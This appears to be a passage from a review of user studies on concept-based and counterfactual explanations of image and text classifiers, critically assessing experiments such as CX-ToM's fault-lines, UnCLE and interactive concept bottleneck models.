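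A different discovery method has also done better, though on text. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a forward simulation test, in which people used explanations to infer the outputs of classifiers for beer reviews and news articles. With the paper's own method, they were correct 98% of the time for the reviews and 87% for the news, compared with 83% and 78% with an older concept method. People did worse with no explanation than with either method, which shows that automatically discovered concepts can help people predict a model's output. However, the method's developers ran the test themselves, and inferring outputs from explanations is easier than working out what a model relies on.

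Sixt and colleagues reply that overlapping attributes are common in real pictures. In a photograph of a face, for example, the same pixels carry information about race and gender, so any method that explains by highlighting regions will have trouble separating such attributes. Their result therefore seems to be strong evidence against unnamed, highlighted concepts where attributes overlap, but weak evidence about named concepts.

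A replication with a different concept method would help settle this, but none seems to have appeared. Sixt and colleagues released the pictures, the model and the study materials. They estimated that repeating both their studies would cost about £2,500, and comparing a single new method with the grid about £1,400.

### Concepts with names

Ramaswamy and colleagues did test named concepts. Their model sorted photographs into scene types, and the explanation of each type was a list of weighted concepts. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa subtracts 1.3. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph while the interface added up the scores for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example images for each scene instead of concepts.

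| Explanation | Participants | Relevant concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct prediction of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

All four groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The group shown 8 concepts scored about five points higher than the group shown example images, but scores varied so much between people that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −10 to +20 points. The experiment is too small to show whether concepts help more than examples, but it does show that people take longer with concepts.

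The prediction scores are also a weaker measure of understanding than they seem. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the scores from the ticked boxes, taking the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction. They also chose only photographs for which the correct ticks would lead to the model's actual output. A participant who recognised every concept would therefore have scored 100% without understanding how the model worked. Errors came from missing things in the photographs, and they were frequent enough to cancel most of the advantage that this setup gave the concept groups.

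Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. When they showed participants how explanations become more accurate as they get longer, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% wanted 64. But prediction scores barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody did the task with 64. The evidence for the limit comes from recognition, time and preference, and the study doesn't show that performance collapses beyond it. The recommendation is still a problem for the bird model of Koh and colleagues, which uses 112 concepts.

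### Readable explanations that may be wrong

Someone can read a list of concepts correctly and still form a false belief about the model, because the list also depends on the photographs used to produce it. When Ramaswamy and colleagues switched from one collection of photographs to another, the leading concepts for a hockey arena changed from grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard to plaything and road.

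They also tried a method that labels individual units of the network with the concept each responds to most. About half of the 123 units received very different labels depending on which of the two collections was used. One unit was labeled a pool-table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second.

Dogs appear in 12% of the photographs in one collection and 0.5% in the other, which may be why "dog" seemed important for corn fields with only one of them. Bedroom photographs in that collection tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. An auditor who read the corn-field explanation might report that the model was biased towards dogs, when the odd result came from the photographs used to explain it. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a collection that resembles the model's training data, but they admit that few large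 collections have concept labels.

Many concepts are also harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, the explanation for "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. If a network can recognise bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably isn't recognising bathrooms by first finding the toilet.

To measure this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers for each concept on a standard network's features. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures containing the concept above those without it, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept was. The median score was 7.6% for the scene concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. They argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier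 to learn than the class. Failing this test is a good reason to doubt that the model uses a concept, though passing it wouldn't prove that it does.

### Counterfactuals compared with no explanation

Ordinary counterfactuals look better in experiments that compare them with no explanation. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *Let’s go to the Alien Zoo*, had people play a game of feeding a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose how many leaves of each of five plants to serve, and a model predicted whether the pack would grow or shrink. After every second round, all players saw a summary of their last two choices. Half of them also saw counterfactuals, alternative meals that would have led to a better result. These were feature-level counterfactuals because they changed the numbers of leaves directly and involved no concepts.

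In the first experiment, the pack of aliens grew faster with more of plant 2, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. Players began with 20 aliens, and by the last round all 19 players without counterfactuals were down to the minimum of two. The 20 players with counterfactuals did better, and the difference was significant from round 9. They were also better at identifying which plants mattered and which didn't.

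Kuhl and colleagues then dropped the condition on plant 5 and tested 43 more people. Counterfactuals again led to larger packs, this time from round 5, but the two groups no longer differed in how well they could name the relevant plants. Groups of just over 20 are too small to rule out a difference. Even so, the result suggests that players may have done well partly by copying the counterfactuals, since each one is a better meal that a player can serve in the next round without knowing why it works.

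Another weakness of the comparison is that each counterfactual gave players an extra fact about the model, a meal with a better result, while players in the other group received nothing in its place. Sixt and colleagues gave every group the same number of pictures and detected no advantage of counterfactuals over plain examples. Running the alien game with a third group that sees successful meals chosen at random would show whether counterfactuals are better than extra examples.

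Earlier studies that Kuhl and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, counterfactuals helped people identify which features mattered in a system that advised diabetes patients. In another, "what if" explanations gave people no advantage when they explored a system with abstract inputs labelled A, B and C.

### Learning about birds

An explanation can also teach people the task that the model performs. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, tried this with a bird classifier. Their method takes photographs of two species and looks for the patch of the second photograph that, when it replaces a patch of the first, moves the model's prediction most towards the second species. It repeats this until the prediction changes. The result might show that the model would have predicted "cormorant" if one bird's beak had looked like the other's, but the explanation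 only marks the two patches, and the viewer has to recognise that they show beaks.

In each short session, a participant learned to tell two species apart from nine training photographs and then classified five new ones from memory. After a mistake in training, one group was told only that the answer was wrong. A second group was also shown a heatmap of the regions behind the model's prediction, and a third was shown the counterfactual patches instead of the heatmap. Accuracy on the new photographs was 71% with no explanation, 74% with heatmaps and 79% with counterfactuals.

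The 26 participants were graduate students in machine learning. The differences are not statistically convincing, since Goyal and colleagues report 87% confidence that counterfactuals beat plain feedback and 51% that they beat heatmaps, both below the usual standard of 95%. Nine people without machine learning knowledge improved from 62% to 72%, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

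All of these scores count correct species, so they don't measure what anyone learned about the model.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

To find a model's faults, people need the explanations of its wrong predictions to look wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 950 participants in total. It used two methods that produce heatmaps and two that match parts of the image to prototypes, which are similar patches from training photographs. None of the four methods gives named concepts or counterfactuals, though a prototype resembles an unnamed concept with a single example.

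In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The bird labels were hidden, so participants had to rely on the explanation. Depending on the explanation method, they accepted 66% to 76% of the correct bird predictions and 54% to 67% of the incorrect ones. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when they are wrong.

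The design does not fully support this conclusion. No group judged predictions without an explanation, because there would have been nothing to judge with the labels hidden. Some of the agreement may therefore come from a general tendency to say yes. But the studies clearly show that people were poor at using these explanations to catch mistakes.

In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so they could not simply agree with everything. When the model was right about a bird, they succeeded between 34% and 71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was wrong, which is when people most need explanations, success fell to 26% and 32% for the heatmap methods, the only ones Kim, Meister and colleagues tested in this case.

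Another problem with the prototype methods is that they rely on the model's scores for how similar two patches are, and people often disagreed with those scores. For one method, the correlation between the scores and people's ratings was only 0.06. A patch may therefore represent one thing in the model and mean something else to the person looking at it.

### Noticing a bias and objecting to it

Newer experiments suggest that people may see evidence of a bias without treating it as a fault. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI explained each judgement with image snippets that supposedly activated the network in a similar way. If the original image showed someone walking on the tracks, snippets of people doing various things on the tracks would suggest that the AI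 had learned to recognise the general danger. Participants rated the AI no higher with these snippets than with snippets that all showed the same wrong action.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) then tested a feature that should not matter. Their 59 participants saw five concept images with each judgement. If all five shared a feature with the original image, such as the person's distance from the tracks, the AI had used that feature, and if the feature varied, the AI had ignored it. An AI that had learned to recognise danger should therefore produce images with similar distances and different backgrounds.

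Participants rated the AI higher for using relevant features. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave it about 60 when distance stayed the same and 49 when it varied. For the background, the ratings were 55 and 54, which is not a significant difference. Forty of the 59 people showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and only 5 preferred a varied one. When distance varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They had all watched a video warning that concept images can be too similar, and that this raises doubts about whether the AI will work on new scenes.

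Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, so the ratings don't show whether they had noticed that it used the background. They might have noticed and not cared. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered the easier question of which features matter for danger, and ignored the background because it isn't one of them. Asking directly about each attribute, as in the experiment with Peeky and Stretchy, would distinguish between these possibilities. The participants were also novices judging a simulated system, and railway safety experts might respond differently.

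Müller and Klausing cite four earlier studies as evidence that concept-based explanations can help people detect biases, and suggest that those biases were easier to spot because a single patch, such as a watermark, revealed them. The four studies are weaker evidence than they appear, because one is the experiment with 1,150 participants, which Kim, Meister and colleagues describe as a study of heatmaps, and the title of another is a warning that explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

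### AI models as the judges

Some recent work uses AI instead of people to search for biases. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent lists hypotheses about a classifier, for example that a dog classifier responds more strongly to white dogs. It then tests them on images and revises the list until it is confident enough to report a bias. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a language model to classify the concepts in an explanation as relevant or irrelevant to the prediction. It found that many predictions depend on both relevant concepts and irrelevant ones, such as water in pictures of ships.

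These methods may well find more biases than a person looking at a grid of images would. But they don't test whether the explanations help people, because nobody has to interpret the explanations for a bias to be found.

*DEXTER* (2025) presents a system that writes a report on a classifier's biases. In a user study, 100 online workers rated, from 1 to 5, how well such reports reflected the presence or absence of a gender bias that the researchers had planted. These ratings test whether the bias is visible in the report. To test whether the report improves people's understanding of the classifier, the researchers would also have to ask the workers to predict how it treats new photographs.

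## Tests of counterfactuals stated in concepts

In the experiments described so far, people saw concepts or counterfactuals, but no explanation that combined the two. Several methods now produce counterfactuals stated in concepts. To get a different output, some change the concept values, some the network's activations and some the image itself. Only some of the developers have tested these explanations with people, and what those tests can show depends on how the method works.

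### A second set of concept values

Dominici and colleagues built the counterfactual into a concept bottleneck model, which computes its label from predicted concepts. Their version works in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the image $x$ into a short list of numbers, $z$. A concept predictor turns $z$ into concept values $\hat{c}$, and the last stage computes the label $\hat{y}$ from these.
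2. The user asks for a different label, $y'$. A second encoder takes $z$, $\hat{c}$, $\hat{y}$ and $y'$ and produces a new list, $z'$.
3. The same concept predictor turns $z'$ into a second set of concept values, $\hat{c}'$. The same last stage computes a label from them, which should be $y'$.

The explanation is whatever differs between $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{c}'$. In the knee X-ray example, that was the narrow joint space.

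During training, each image comes with a randomly chosen $y'$. Leaving out weights and some regularising terms, training maximises

$$\log p(c \mid z) + \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(y' \mid c') - D(q_z, q_{z'})$$

The first two terms reward correct concepts and a correct label, and the third rewards a counterfactual that gets the requested label. The last term penalises the distance between $q_z$ and $q_{z'}$, the distributions from which the model draws $z$ and $z'$. This keeps the counterfactual close to the original, so that few concepts change. The trained model generates counterfactuals without searching. On the bird data, with 118 concepts, this took a few seconds, while two search-based methods took up to a few hours.

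Learning to generate counterfactuals also changes the model. Dominici and colleagues trained models on pictures of shapes in which colour correlated strongly with the correct label. Changing the colour had an average effect of 0.17 on the predictions of an ordinary bottleneck model, but only 0.02 on those of a model that had also learned to generate counterfactuals. This may well be an improvement, but if people did better with the new model than with an ordinary one, the reason could be either the counterfactuals or the new model's reliance on fewer concepts. To separate the two, a test would need a group that used the new model with its counterfactuals hidden.

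No such test exists yet, because the evaluation involved no people.

### Fault-lines

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, start from an ordinary trained network and no list of concepts. They use the term "fault-lines" for the features that people focus on when they imagine an alternative to what happened. For a picture that the network labels "goat", the fault-line to "sheep" might be to add wool and remove the beard and horns. The method finds it as follows:

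1. It finds the regions of each training picture that most affected the network's class scores, using a standard heatmap method called Grad-CAM.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar regions, for example patches of stripes or patches of wool. Each group becomes a concept.
3. Concept activation vectors show which concepts matter to the original class and which to the alternative class.
4. A search looks for the smallest set of concepts to remove and add that changes the label.

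The last step solves

$$\min_{\delta_{\text{pred}},\, \delta_{\text{alt}}} \; \alpha\, D(\delta_{\text{pred}}, \delta_{\text{alt}}) + \beta\, \lVert \delta_{\text{pred}} \rVert_1 + \lambda\, \lVert \delta_{\text{alt}} \rVert_1$$

where $\delta_{\text{pred}}$ and $\delta_{\text{alt}}$ hold the changes to the concepts of the original and the alternative class. The term $D$ penalises changes that fail to put the alternative class ahead by a set margin. The other two terms push most of the changes to exactly zero, which keeps the list short. Like the method of Abid and colleagues, the search alters the network's activations and never produces a picture of the woolly goat, so a user can't look at the result and judge whether it makes sense.

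Akula and colleagues report 57 concepts for 80 classes of everyday photographs. They removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they could not find a way to filter them automatically. Participants therefore saw a curated selection of the method's output, and anyone applying the method to a new network would have to do the same cleaning.

A second component chooses which alternative class to explain, using an estimate of what the user already understands (the "ToM" in the title stands for theory of mind). If the network labels a picture "woman", a user who doubts that it can tell women from men should see the fault-line to "man", while one who doubts that it can recognise people at all should see the fault-line to "deer". The system learned to make this choice from sessions with 15 people. It received a reward when a person correctly answered a question about the network's important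 features, and a larger reward when this took fewer turns.

### Edited images

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents UnCLE, which adapts existing explanation methods, including LORE, and needs no access to the model's internals. LORE makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small decision tree to the results. A branch that ends in a different label gives a counterfactual by showing which alterations lead to that label.

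UnCLE alters whole objects in photographs, whereas the original LORE masks fragments that often don't correspond to anything in particular. One model outlines the objects, and a diffusion model (a type of image generator) blends selected ones into the background. LORE then runs as before. An explanation took about 870 altered copies and 13 seconds on average. In a separate check, an object detector confirmed that 98% of edited photographs met the requirements for which objects they should contain.

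Anyone can look at the altered copies because they are real pictures. However, the method for photographs starts from objects already in the picture, so it can find that the label depends on the goat's horns but not that adding wool would change the label to "sheep".

In *CoLa-DCE*, Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024) also use a diffusion model, but they steer it with signals from inside the classifier. Their target is the class of the most similar reference picture that the classifier labels differently. They measure how strongly each channel in one layer of the classifier would push the score towards that target. (A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different places.) They keep the few strongest channels, treat each as a concept, and use them to guide the diffusion model as it redraws the photograph. The user sees the new picture and, for each channel, some example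 patches and a map of where the change should occur.

With 20 channels, the redrawn photographs got the target label 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% when all channels could contribute. The 20-channel figures are that high partly because Motzkus and colleagues lift the restriction to the chosen channels for the last 50 steps of drawing. They see no meaningful visible change in the picture from this, but if invisible changes help to flip the label, the listed concepts don't fully explain why it flipped.

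Motzkus and colleagues evaluated the method with automatic metrics and examples, but not with participants. In one example, the classifier mistakes a brambling for a junco, and they conclude that the photograph lacks an orange chest and a blue-grey head, among other things. They wrote this description themselves, since the system supplies only patches and maps. Sixt and colleagues' participants did badly with a similar display of unnamed, highlighted components, so it would be worth checking whether other people interpret the patches as Motzkus and colleagues did.

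### What people learned from fault-lines

The most ambitious human test of concept counterfactuals is the one for fault-lines. Akula and colleagues recruited 150 people with no background in computer vision and 60 who had experience of training image classifiers. They randomly divided the non-experts into eleven groups of 12 and the experts into eleven groups of 5, which accounts for only 132 and 55 of the recruits. Participants first saw 25 pictures with the network's output, and all groups but one also saw explanations. They then took a forward simulation test, in which they had to identify the network's output for eight new pictures with no explanation on screen.

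The table gives the average scores in percent. It leaves out three further heatmap methods.

| Explanation during the learning phase | Concepts? | Counterfactual? | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (label-only support) | no | no | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | no | no | 29.2 | 39.1 |
| LIME (highlighted regions) | no | no | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Concept activation vectors | yes | no | 49.7 | 55.1 |
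| Contrastive pixel changes | no | yes | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| Goyal and colleagues' swapped patches | no | yes | 50.9 | 64.5 |
| Fault-lines, chosen at random | yes | yes | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Fault-lines, chosen for the user | yes | yes | 72.1 | 74.5 |

The comparison is unusually informative in principle because some groups saw only concepts, some only counterfactuals, and some both. For non-experts, concepts alone and counterfactuals alone were each at most about five points better than LIME, while the two together were 23 points better, so the combination seems to achieve something that neither does alone. For experts, most of the improvement seems to come from the counterfactual form, and adding concepts brings another 6 to 9 points.

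The groups are far too small for such a detailed reading. Delaney and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of the experiment, in which each expert group had two people answering five questions each. They estimated that a ten-group design needs several hundred participants. The newer experiment has more data, but each expert group still gave only 40 answers, so the six-point difference between fault-lines and swapped patches is only two or three answers.

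Each non-expert group gave 96 answers. If the scores are plain percentages of these answers, and two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier sample-size example, then the 18-point gap between randomly chosen fault-lines and contrastive pixel changes has a p-value of about 0.025. That would be significant if it were the only comparison, but not after correcting for comparing fault-lines with ten other groups.

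Akula and colleagues report significant differences, but the spread they give is implausibly small. The best non-expert group has an average of 72.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A person who answers eight questions can only score a multiple of 12.5%, so a group with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 5 points. Either the scores are not plain percentages or the reported figure does not measure differences between people.

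It is also unclear what the score measures. The paper calls it "justified trust" and defines it as the share of the network's correct predictions that a participant expects to be correct, plus the share of its mistakes that the participant expects to be mistakes. In the experiment as described, however, participants had to identify the predicted class. Random guessing gets 6.6%, which fits a choice among about 15 classes, not between "right" and "wrong".

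If so, the baseline of 21% is strangely low. If the network is reasonably accurate, a person who ignores the explanations and names the animal in the picture should match its output much more often. The test pictures may have been unusual, and Akula and colleagues do not report how they selected them. There were only eight pictures, so a few that happened to suit fault-lines could account for much of the result.

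Even if the advantage is real, it could come from extra information rather than from the concepts or the counterfactual form. A fault-line from goat to sheep gives the participant information about both animals, while a concept score for "goat" covers only one. Knowing what separates two classes helps when the test is to choose between them. To rule this out, another group would have to see the important concepts of both classes without being told which changes would flip the label. The hand-cleaning also needs a control, such as a fault-line group that sees the method's raw output or a concept group whose material was cleaned in the same way.

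Akula and colleagues repeated the test on two other networks, and fault-lines came first again. For non-experts, fault-lines chosen for the user were 13 to 16 points ahead of the best other method. Each group had only four non-experts or two experts, so these results add little evidence. In another small test, four people per group saw explanations from two networks and judged which network was more reliable. The fault-line group picked the better one with an average confidence of 7.7 out of 9, and the group with concept activation vectors also picked it, with a confidence of 4.9. Four people who guessed would all pick the better network one time in 16.

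A larger experiment in the same paper, with 120 people in three groups, tested adapting explanations to the user. One group looked at blurred photographs and asked questions, and the system responded by revealing parts of the picture. This group later predicted the system's behaviour better than people who had seen only its answers, or its answers with saliency maps. This is better evidence, but the explanations included no counterfactuals and no concepts to change. In the fault-line experiment, adapting the choice to the user added only three or four points.

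### Predicting the effect of an edit

Liu and colleagues tested UnCLE with 18 graduate students who had experience in machine learning but not in explainable AI. Each question showed a photograph, the classifier's label and an explanation, followed by five edited versions of the photograph. For each version, participants predicted whether the classifier's label would change. They answered ten questions, some with UnCLE's counterfactuals and some with explanations from an existing method that gives every object in the picture a positive or negative score.

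| | Concept scores | Concept counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a different label | 29.3% of pictures | 36.1% of pictures |
| Correct when they predicted this | 82.8% | 97.0% |

If the two explanations appeared equally often, people made about 450 predictions with each. They wrongly predicted a new label about 23 times with concept scores and about 5 times with counterfactuals. The difference seems too large to be due to chance, although Liu and colleagues report no significance test for it and the predictions come from only 18 people.

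The table does not show how often people missed a change of label. Participants had to answer "no" both when they expected the same label and when the explanation didn't allow them to decide, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the "no" answers were right. A person who says "yes" only in the most obvious cases can score almost perfectly on this measure.

Both explanations referred to whole objects, so the gain must come from the form of the explanation, not the concepts. The counterfactual version highlighted part of the photograph and stated that the classifier would choose another class if that part changed, so participants could answer just by checking whether it had changed. The version with scores was much harder to use because it didn't show how much of the total score the picture could lose before the label changed. A fairer comparison would add that threshold to the scores.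 If people then did equally well with both versions, the benefit would come from stating the rule, not from using a counterfactual.

The way participants were selected makes it even harder to interpret the result as understanding. Liu and colleagues wanted people to rely on the explanations rather than their own expectations, so they gave candidates a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation and kept only those who followed it. This is a sensible way to make sure that people have read the instructions. But when everyone follows the rule on the screen, the share of correct answers mostly measures how accurate the rule is. A computer could have calculated that without participants by applying the rule to the same pictures. The experiment does add evidence that people can see which edits the rule covers.

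The test pictures also came from the same kind of editing that UnCLE uses to find its rules. It would be interesting to see whether people could use the counterfactuals to predict the label of a different photograph, as they would need to do to learn something about the classifier.

In a second task, the same students used UnCLE's "sufficient conditions", which state what must stay in the picture for the label to stay the same. When they predicted an unchanged label, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for concept scores. This 8-point gain was smaller than the 14-point gain in the counterfactual task. The difference is only weak evidence that people find counterfactuals easier to apply, because the two tasks used different questions and the rules may have differed in accuracy.

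### Separating concepts from the counterfactual form

Neither experiment shows whether stating counterfactuals in concepts helps, the hypothesis that motivates these methods. In the UnCLE test, both groups of explanations used concepts. The original LORE, which produces the same type of rule for arbitrary fragments of the picture, was a natural comparison for Liu and colleagues. They compared the two versions with automatic metrics but did not show the original to participants.

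A direct test would need four groups, each shown a different kind of explanation: region scores, concept scores, counterfactuals stated in regions, or counterfactuals stated in concepts. The explanations would have to cover the same model and the same pair of classes, and use about the same number of pictures. A fifth group, given only labels, would show whether any of the explanations is better than none.

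Such an experiment is feasible but not small. If each person makes ten predictions, with the same correlation of 0.05, detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct requires about 50 people in each of two groups. The more interesting question is whether concepts help *more* when the explanation is counterfactual. Answering it means comparing two differences, and detecting a ten-point gap between them requires about 100 people in each of four groups. The total of 400 is about twice the number in Akula and colleagues' main experiment, but they divided their participants among 22 groups.

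### When two counterfactuals are equally correct

Often several counterfactuals are true of the model and equally short, and a method has to choose between them. Sieger, Heindorf and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning*, studied this for classifiers that are written as logical definitions. Such a classifier might count a person as a mother if she is female and has a child. (Logicians call the whole definition a concept. In the terms of explainable AI, the concepts are the single facts, such as being female.)

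The method finds each way of deleting facts about a person so that the definition no longer applies, and keeps those with the fewest deletions. For "mother", it can delete either "female" or "has a child". It then selects the changed person who most resembles the people in the database who aren't mothers. The aim is to describe somebody who could plausibly exist.

Sieger and colleagues then surveyed 72 people aged 20 to 69, with technical and non-technical jobs. Participants read counterfactuals from an imaginary AI that classified relatives and animals. One example was that the AI would not have called an animal a turtle if the animal had no scales. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how helpful each counterfactual was for understanding the decision.

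For all six family classes, people rated the counterfactual about a relative higher than the one about gender, and only the ratings for relatives were clearly above the middle of the scale. For animals, people found counterfactuals about laying eggs helpful whenever they appeared, but the other ratings showed no consistent pattern. The method's choices matched the ratings perfectly in the family scenario. In the animal scenario, one version of the method picked only three of the ten counterfactuals that people found helpful, along with five that they did not.

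The two family counterfactuals in each pair had the same form and length, so the difference in ratings must come from which concept they mentioned. Sieger and colleagues suspect that people prefer features that are rare and therefore characteristic. Half of all people are female, so a reader learns very little from being told that a mother would not be a mother if she were male. Both explanations are equally good by the standard rule of making the smallest change, which suggests that the rule misses something that matters to people.

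The survey can't show whether the counterfactual form helped, because participants saw only counterfactual explanations. They might have given the same ratings to a plain statement such as "this person is a mother because she has a child". Including such statements for comparison would have tested this. The ratings also measure only how useful participants found the explanations, since they did not have to predict any classifications.

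### Counterfactuals that people draw themselves

To study which change a counterfactual should show, Delaney and colleagues asked people to make the counterfactuals themselves. They randomly picked 50 digits and 30 doodles that two networks had mislabeled. Participants saw each image with its wrong and right labels, and used a simple drawing tool to change the image so that the network would label it correctly. Forty-two people edited the digits and five edited the doodles.

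Half of the people in the digit study were also told to make the *smallest* changes needed. Four algorithms also produced counterfactuals for the same images. One was the original method of Wachter and colleagues, and the other three add terms or image generators meant to keep the results realistic.

Three of the algorithms, including Wachter and colleagues' method, made much smaller changes than people did, even people who had tried to change as little as possible. The fourth, which redraws the whole image with a generator, made changes about as large as people's but often failed to produce any counterfactual for the doodles. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed pixels in ways that are hard to see. Rotor blades are a concept as the methods above use the term, so people seem to produce concept counterfactuals without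 being asked to.

The network also gave the correct digit a higher average probability after people's edits (0.94) than after the algorithms' edits (at most 0.66). Part of this difference comes from the algorithms' design, since a method that searches for the smallest change will stop soon after the label flips.

Delaney and colleagues averaged 42 human edits of a digit into one image to compare them with a single edit by an algorithm. Averaging removes individual quirks, so the combined image may look more typical than most of the drawings that went into it. This could help explain why the human counterfactuals resembled typical members of the correct class. Averaging can't explain why people's changes were larger, because the averaged image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average.

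The task itself may matter more. Participants knew that the digit was a 5 and that the program had read it as a 3, and they had to help the program, so the obvious response was to draw a better 5. A small change might better explain the misreading because it points to the exact stroke that caused it. Asking another group to show what caused the error would test whether people still make large edits when they are trying to explain it. In addition, the participants were computer science students, and the doodle study was only a pilot.

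People added pixels more often than they erased them, which agrees with earlier findings in psychology that people tend to imagine additions. UnCLE's counterfactuals for photographs and those in the family survey remove things, while fault-lines can add or remove them. If people find additions more natural, methods that only remove concepts may be needlessly hard to understand, but no experiment has compared adding concepts with removing them.

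Delaney and colleagues did not show the human-made counterfactuals to a second group of people, so it isn't known whether anyone would learn more from them. They describe an earlier doodle experiment by Cai and colleagues that suggests an answer. When the classifier failed to recognise a drawing of an avocado, some people saw other drawings of avocados, and some saw similar drawings from other classes, such as pears. Seeing other avocados improved people's ratings of how well they understood the system, but seeing similar drawings from other classes did not. A typical example of the right class may therefore help more than a contrast with the wrong one. Another possible reason is that the contrast group could see examples from three classes at once, which may have been confusing.

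## Experiments on decisions made with concept explanations

Several research groups have tested whether people make better decisions when they can see a model's concepts, and some also let people change the concepts. Changing a concept in a concept bottleneck model lets people ask their own what-if questions. All the systems gave concept-based explanations and none suggested counterfactuals, so the only counterfactuals were those people found themselves.

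### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 705 participants in two studies. In the first study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species, Le Conte's or Savannah. Emails are more familiar to most people than these sparrows, but the email concepts, such as "operational tone", are partly a matter of opinion, whereas anyone can check a sparrow concept such as a striped chest.

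Each model used six concepts, three pointing to each class, because long lists overload people. Participants received no support, the model's label only, the label with fixed concepts, or the label with concepts they could change. Each concept appeared as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it hadn't. In the last group, clicking a box switched the concept and updated the label, and a second click restored the original value. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table gives the percentage that people classified correctly.

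| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83 | 83 |

For emails, people with any of the three kinds of support did significantly better than people without support, and the three supported groups did not differ significantly from each other. For sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. However, the concept groups' lead of three or four points over the label-only group was not significant, so the results do not show that the concepts made the difference. They are consistent with the concepts having a modest benefit or none.

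In the email study, the concept groups' instructions described the six features and listed which class each one predicted, for example that pressure to act quickly suggests fraud. The label-only group's instructions left this out, so some of the concept groups' two-point lead may come from the instructions rather than the model's explanations. Researchers could measure how much by adding a control group that received the list but never saw which concepts the model had detected.

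### The people who changed concepts

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow study, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, just significantly higher than with label-only support (p = 0.049). They base their conclusion that the interactive part of the model is especially helpful mainly on this result.

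The exclusion removed the least engaged members of only one group. The averages imply that the 30 excluded people were right about 77% of the time. They might have done better if they had used the boxes, or they might have been less careful people who would have scored low in any group.

Bogani and colleagues' regression tables suggest that the same exclusion improved results in the email study by a comparable amount. Before the exclusion, people who could change the email concepts had 1.65 times the odds of a correct answer compared with people without support, and after it they had 2.04 times the odds. This corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 83% to roughly 85%, which is not much smaller than the rise for sparrows, though it wasn't enough for a significant lead over the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues think self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation because they see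 no comparable improvement in the email study, but self-selection would produce this kind of rise in both studies.

Comparing *everyone* who could change concepts with everyone who saw fixed ones gives a better estimate. For sparrows, the difference was about one percentage point. If the option only affected the 65% of people who used it, the average benefit to them was about $1 / 0.65 \approx 1.5$ points. For emails, there was no difference. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but they give little support to the claim that changing concepts helps more than reading them.

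The sparrow study does contain some better evidence for interventions. Participants were right about 88% of the photographs where they changed at least one concept and 79% of those where they changed none, in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between photographs. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. But participants chose when to intervene, and someone who notices a stripe that the model has missed is likely to name the right species whether or not they click the box. Disabling the boxes on randomly chosen photographs would show the effect of the clicking itself.

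Some of the clicks were corrections rather than what-if questions, because the email instructions asked people who agreed with the label but disagreed with the concepts to correct the concepts anyway. The boxes also didn't show the strength, between −1 and 1, that the model gives each concept. A click replaces a mild "probably absent" with a definite "present". Two emails with the same blue boxes could therefore get different labels, which makes it harder to learn the model's rule by experimenting.

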